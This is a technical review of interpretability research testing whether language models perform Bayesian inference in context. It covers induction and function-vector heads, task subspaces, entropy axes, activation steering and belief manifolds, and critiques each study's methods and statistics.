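Because nobody knows the prior of a language model trained on text, researchers can't compare its activations with an exact posterior. Most have therefore looked for individual parts of a possible circuit, such as heads that retrieve earlier tokens, activations that identify the task, or directions that track uncertainty.

To connect these parts to Bayesian inference, researchers would have to vary the evidence or the prior and check whether the log-odds of the tasks change by the amount Bayes' rule predicts.

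### Heads that copy and heads that identify the task

The best-known candidate is the induction head, which small transformers also learn when trained on Markov chains. In *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention-only models with up to three layers. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training that the models got better at using context. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Removing the heads made the models worse at using context.

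Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. Adding the resulting "function vector" to the model's activations on a prompt without examples made the model perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To measure induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head scored highly if, at each repeated token, it attended to the token that had followed the first occurrence. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt with ten examples, replaced one head's output with its average over correct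 prompts for the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores are still related, because in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

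When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to their overlap with function-vector heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of the two removals widened with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

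The older finding also holds on its original measure, which is how well a model uses long contexts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed this ability more than removing function-vector heads did. Induction heads therefore seem to matter more for predicting ordinary text, and function-vector heads for few-shot tasks.

Neither score can identify a Bayesian circuit. In a repeated list of random tokens, nearly every token has exactly one earlier match, so a head that copies a single match scores as well as one that averages over all matches. To find a statistical induction head, researchers would need to use prompts in which the same token has several different continuations and check that the head weights them by frequency.

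A function vector is an average over prompts, which removes any differences in certainty between them. Yin and Steinhardt also used the same amount of evidence, ten correct examples, in every evaluation prompt and did not vary a prior. Their results show that function-vector heads carry information about which task to perform, but do not show that the heads carry the task's probability. This has not been shown for the task vectors in small Markov-chain networks either, although the exact posteriors are known for those networks.

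### From separate examples to one task

Information about the task has to travel from the examples to the end of the prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced this route in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The model first processes the examples in context, then gathers the task information at the last position through the label tokens.

The hand-built pooling circuits also encode evidence before they combine it. But if examples are independent once the task is fixed, a Bayesian circuit can compute each example's likelihood separately, without one example influencing how the model encodes another. That extra influence suggests something more complicated than the simplest pooling circuit. The path information takes through the model doesn't by itself show whether the model gives each example the right weight.

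In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found what they call lexical task heads, attention heads whose outputs describe the task in words. They applied the logit lens to each head and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities", and for antonyms other heads produce "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

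To test what these heads do, researchers copied the heads' average outputs from full prompts into bare ones such as "Japan:" and scaled them up. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance across 17 tasks. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

When Yang and colleagues gave the model more examples, more of the heads became active and their outputs grew. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the size of their outputs correlated positively with accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model may accumulate evidence in these heads.

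Another experiment comes closer to varying the strength of the evidence. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name a product's producer, but the example about the missile Hwasong-6 also fits the task of naming a product's country. Replacing a clear example with an ambiguous one like this weakened the response of the heads for the intended task and strengthened the response of the heads for the competing task.

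A Bayesian model would show this pattern, but so would a model that gives each task one point for every example that fits it. Removing the missile example, instead of replacing it, would distinguish the two models. If the example is equally likely under both tasks, removing it would not change the odds between them in the Bayesian model. In the points model, removing it would raise the producer task's share from two points out of three to one out of one.

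The size of a head's output also does not measure log-odds by itself. When Yang and colleagues moderately amplified the heads for "Python" in a prompt that called for JavaScript, the model wrote Python 90% of the time. With stronger amplification, it only repeated the word "Python". Once a model is nearly certain of the language, more evidence should leave its code almost unchanged, so the stronger edit probably pushed the activations outside their normal range.

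In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of information in whole subspaces of the residual stream. In their main task, the model reads descriptions paired with words and then has to name what a new description refers to, such as the moon for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B was right 74.6% of the time with one example and 88.0% with 24.

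They identified a subspace shared by the middle and late layers, and copied only this part of the activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. With 24 examples, the patch worked best around layers 40 to 42:

| Corrupted part of the prompt | Lost log-probability that the patch recovered |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 90.9% |
| Labels in the examples | 87.8% |
| Description in the query | 98.2% |

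Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 in the most affected layers, cutting its probability to less than 37% of the original. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had much smaller effects in both tests. This comparison favours the chosen subspace. Xu and colleagues' method tends to select directions in which the activations vary a lot, so patching that subspace also moves more information. A random subspace with the same share of the variance would be a fairer control.

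Subspaces from different sets of examples became more alike as the number of examples grew. Xu and colleagues did not compare the subspaces with a prior or posterior, but their task would allow that comparison. A vague description such as "a glowing object in the night sky" fits both the moon and a star, so researchers could make one answer more common in the examples and check whether the activations move by the amount expected under Bayesian inference.

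### Three geometric measures of inference

A Bayesian circuit also has to account for how uncertain the task is. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of this in models from the Pythia, Phi, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They searched for three geometric patterns, involving value vectors, keys and attention weights, that they had identified in small transformers trained on tasks with known posteriors.

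The researchers recorded the last layer's value vectors at the final token of 75 varied prompts and found the direction along which these vectors varied most. They then correlated each prompt's position along this direction with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. The absolute correlation, used because the sign is arbitrary, was 0.32 in Pythia-410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama-3.2-1B. On mathematics prompts, which the researchers expected to isolate a single kind of inference, the correlations were lower, at 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51 respectively.

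This direction, like a probe on a late layer, may only reflect the forecast the model is about to give. It could therefore exist in any model whose confidence varies, even one that is badly overconfident or counts the latest example twice.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much of the variation lies in a few directions. Restricting the prompts to mathematics raised the share in the top two directions from 51.4% to 73.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 60.6% to 63.5% in Phi-2. Mathematics prompts also have less varied vocabulary and syntax, as the researchers acknowledge, so the increase does not necessarily reflect inference. The figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives the top direction's share for Pythia-410M on mixed prompts as 79.6% in a table and 12–25% in the text.

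The second measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between the columns of each key matrix, which Agarwal and colleagues again expect to be low if the keys represent separate hypotheses. The random baseline is √(2/(πd)), as in the small networks, where d is now the width of the residual stream:

| Model | Similarity after training | Expected for random columns |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.11–0.13 | 0.025 |
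| Phi-2 | 0.034–0.051 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.15–0.18 | 0.018 |

The trained keys are two to ten times more similar than random ones. The paper gives this formula and a random baseline of 0.02 to 0.04, but elsewhere uses baselines of 0.11 and 0.40–0.45, which make the trained keys look unusually perpendicular. It attributes values of 0.35–0.45 to models before training. Those values need explaining, because independent random weights should give about 0.025 in Pythia-410M. If those values are correct, training made the keys less similar, but still more similar than independent random keys would be.

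The third measure is how much attention narrows between the first layer and the last. Attention entropy fell by 86% in Phi-2, 82% in Pythia-410M, 31% in Llama-3.2-1B and 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But narrower attention isn't a general sign of Bayesian updating. The hand-built circuit for two coins gives every toss equal weight, however certain the posterior is. A late head can also have low attention entropy because it attends almost entirely to the first token, in which case it retrieves little from the examples.

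### A sentiment task with a known posterior

These measurements used ordinary text, which has no exact posterior to compare with. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also built a task that has one. Each prompt contains 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled words, such as "happy is positive" and "sad is negative", followed by a new word. Their Beta-Bernoulli model assumes an unknown probability θ that a word is positive, with every θ equally likely beforehand. Labels are noisy:

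P(label is "positive", given θ) = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for θ from the labels. The researchers compared its entropy with the entropy of each model's forecast and with position along the main direction in the last layer. They used value vectors for some models and hidden states for Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table ignores the sign of the correlation with exact entropy:

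| Model | Correlation with exact entropy | Correlation with number of examples | Average error of the model's entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 | about 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-410M | about 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

In four models, the direction has a correlation of 0.65 to 0.80 with the exact entropy. But it might only reflect prompt length, and the paper does not report the correlation among prompts with the same number of examples.

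The published figures allow a rough check of whether the number of examples alone could explain the direction's correlation with entropy. If the exact entropy and the number of examples have a correlation of −0.86, the direction in Qwen2.5-7B would have a correlation of 0.92 × 0.86 = 0.79 with entropy even if it contained no other information about the labels. For Pythia-410M, a correlation of −0.81 between entropy and the number of examples would be enough. In Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the direction correlates more strongly with entropy than with the number of examples, so something else, such as the balance of positive and negative labels, probably contributes.

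This check assumes that both correlations come from individual prompts. The paper describes the second as a correlation of averages. But a rank correlation between five distinct averages and five numbers of examples must be a multiple of 0.1, so it cannot be 0.92 or 0.86.

The control with shuffled labels is a bigger problem for the Bayesian interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words in each prompt and found that the orderly movement along the main direction disappeared. They argue that shuffling removes the evidence and returns the posterior to the prior. But under their formula, the posterior depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change. If the models' activations responded to the shuffling, they depended on which label was paired with which word, and that pairing has no effect on this posterior.

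The average errors are also large for this task. The paper defines the exact entropy as that of the posterior over θ, but the model's forecast should be compared with the entropy of the next label. Even after eight positive labels, the correct probability of another is only 0.81, which leaves 0.70 bits of uncertainty. A predictor that ignored the examples and always gave both labels a probability of 0.5 would therefore have an average error of at most 0.12 bits. If the entropy instead concerns whether the new word is really positive, the maximum is 0.20 bits. By either measure, every model in the table had a larger average error than this predictor.

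One reason may be that the models learned the meaning of "happy" in pretraining, while the Bayesian calculation treats all words alike. Invented words would avoid this difficulty. A better test would also use prompts with the same forecast but different amounts of evidence. The probability of another positive label is 0.5 after one positive and one negative label, and also after four of each. One more positive label should raise it to 0.584 in the first case but only to 0.545 in the second. Activations along a direction that encodes the posterior should therefore differ between the two prompts before the extra label is added.

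DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed almost no correlation with entropy, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the way the model compresses its keys and values. But other differences between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the remaining models could be responsible, because the sentiment results omit DeepSeek-LLM-7B, their comparison model from the same developer, which uses ordinary attention.

### Removing the entropy axis

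Agarwal and colleagues tested the causal role of the main direction in Pythia-410M, where they call it the entropy axis. They estimated it from 200 sentiment prompts and tested the intervention on another 300. If v is a value vector and u is the axis, scaled to length one, the intervention replaces v with

v − (v·u)u

They removed the axis at single layers, then at five of the model's 24 layers together. In the five-layer experiment, the correlation between position along the axis and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07. The model's average error on the task and its correlation with the Bayesian answer changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions left the geometry intact and slightly improved both measures.

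The researchers conclude that the axis is a privileged representation of uncertainty but not a bottleneck for the computation. The evidence for "privileged" is weak, because the test almost guarantees the loss of geometry. The edit sets every value vector's component along u to zero, so its position on the axis can no longer correlate with anything. Removing a direction perpendicular to u leaves that position unchanged.

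The behavioural result is more informative because it shows that these forecasts hardly depend on this component of the value vectors. It does not rule out a causal representation of uncertainty elsewhere, since the edit did not change the residual stream directly and the information could reach the output through other layers or directions. Pythia-410M also had an average error of 0.44 bits before the edit, so there was little Bayesian behaviour for the edit to disrupt.

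### Examples and steering as shifts in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied both the number of examples and an internal activation. They used yes-or-no questions about personas, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. They measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to the new question.

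The internal change is activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. The researchers computed this vector as the average activation for answers that fit the persona minus the average for answers that do not. They added it, multiplied by a number m, at the layer where it worked best. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, a·m is the effect of steering, and γN^(1−α) is the accumulated evidence. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to each model's behaviour on each set of questions.

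For illustration, take a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The equation then gives the following probabilities:

| Examples | Without steering | With m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 36 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, so the model reaches even odds after four examples instead of 16. In general, the number of examples needed for even odds is

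N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues repeatedly left out some steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing results. The predicted probabilities closely matched the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation between the predicted and observed number of examples at which the persona took over was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

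The equation also worked when the examples swapped the meanings of sentiment labels (0.96), and somewhat less well for personas the model was already likely to adopt (0.87). These personas provide some variation in the prior, but the researchers estimated b from the model's answers rather than setting it independently.

High correlations are easier to achieve here than they may seem. The steering strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart, so most of the omitted strengths had close neighbours in the data used for the fit. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so it would still be 1 if every predicted probability were half the observed one. The equation is a logistic regression on m and a power of N, and it could describe a model that gradually changes its answers without computing a posterior.

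In the simplest Bayesian model, each example is independent and equally informative, so the evidence grows in proportion to N and the exponent α is zero. Bigelow and colleagues introduced α because earlier studies had found that language models learn from examples according to a power law. With α = 0.5, 16 examples provide only four times as much evidence as one. Bayesian inference can produce such diminishing returns if the examples overlap in content, but the researchers did not derive α from that overlap.

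All the examples in a prompt supported the same persona, so the experiment varied only the amount of evidence. Contradictory examples would test the equation much better. Under the full version of the evidence term, 20 examples for the persona and 10 against it should count as γ × 30^(−α) × (20 − 10). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, that is 1.83, compared with 3.16 for 10 supporting examples alone.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log-odds by about the same amount regardless of the number of examples. But a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect, since priors and evidence add in log-odds. A preference for one word would not explain the shift alone, because the persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half.

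The steering experiments identify a direction that affects behaviour, but not a circuit that computes the log-odds. To link the direction to such a circuit, researchers would have to show that examples affect behaviour by moving the activation along that direction. In the illustration above, 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, as much as steering with m = 2. If both change the same internal variable, 16 examples should move the activation as far along the steering direction as m = 2 does.

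The steering direction may not be fixed. When Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the steering vector with an additional example in the prompt, its similarity to the original dropped sharply. Vectors computed with several examples also had a weaker effect after the researchers scaled all the vectors to equal length. The linear relation also broke down under strong steering, with answers approaching chance even after many examples. The researchers leave open where the model computes likelihoods and which inference algorithm, if any, it uses.

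They also report that the equation describes average behaviour better than individual responses. The equation can fit averages well even if individual forecasts violate Bayes' rule. The forecasts in *From Drift to Coherence* violate it by drifting when a language model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

### Changing an estimate directly

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a distribution whose mean and standard deviation were the latent variables. After 500 numbers, the model's forecast for the next one was approximately Gaussian, with about the right mean and standard deviation. Varying the mean moved the model's activations along a curve, and varying the standard deviation moved them along another curve roughly perpendicular to the first.

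A replication, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), reproduced most of these results, including an intervention on the mean. Moving the activations in a straight line from one mean to another shifted the forecast but also widened it, while moving them along the curve shifted the mean and left the spread almost unchanged over a certain range. The replication did not reproduce the reported accuracy of interpolating between linear probes for different means, even with the original code. It also found that an apparent change in the geometry of the last layers depended on the probe training method.

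When the source changed in the middle of the list, the forecast's mean adjusted quickly and its spread more slowly. A running average over recent numbers would also adjust to a new source, so the adjustment alone is not a sign of Bayesian updating. To test for that, the researchers would have to compare the speed of adjustment with that of a Bayesian observer who has a specified prior about how often sources change.

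The curves also show estimates more clearly than uncertainty about those estimates. If the source's standard deviation is σ and the prior is nearly flat, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n after n numbers. After 500 numbers, that is only 0.045σ, so the width of the forecast comes almost entirely from variation in the source rather than uncertainty about its mean. Prompts with four numbers would show this uncertainty more clearly, because the posterior's standard deviation is then 0.5σ.

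The interventions were at layer 15 of a 16-layer model, close to the output. Editing an earlier layer would be a better test, as with the small networks that track hidden states. As more numbers follow, the edited estimate should move back towards the data, and more slowly if the edited state represents more observations.

### Hand-built components and their closest counterparts

The table compares the parts of the hand-built circuits with the closest components that researchers have found in pretrained language models. "Strong" means that interventions support the specific function, "partial" means that they support a related function, and "weak" means that the resemblance is based only on correlations or behaviour.

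| Hand-built component | Closest component in a language model | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of each example's likelihood | Processing of examples in context in Gemma-2 2B | Weak: the route is similar, but the values have not been matched to likelihoods |
| Head that finds earlier matches and averages what followed | Induction heads | Partial: they retrieve matches, but the standard score does not test averaging by frequency |
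| Head that retrieves labels of similar examples | The label-retrieving heads that Gao and Gao studied | Strong for retrieval, which does not require a posterior |
| Posterior over a list of tasks | Function-vector heads and lexical task heads | Partial: they help select the task, but nobody has matched their outputs to probabilities |
| Sum of evidence from all examples | Growing output of lexical task heads | Weak: it rises with the number of examples, but not by known likelihood ratios |
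| Prior that counts once | Constant shift from activation steering | Weak: a fixed amount of evidence would have the same effect |
| Estimate of an unknown quantity | Curves for the mean and spread of a list of numbers | Partial: edits change the forecast, but close to the output |
| Posterior uncertainty | Entropy axis in the last layer | Weak: removing it from Pythia-410M barely changed behaviour |
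| Correction for the number of examples | No specific component in these studies | None |
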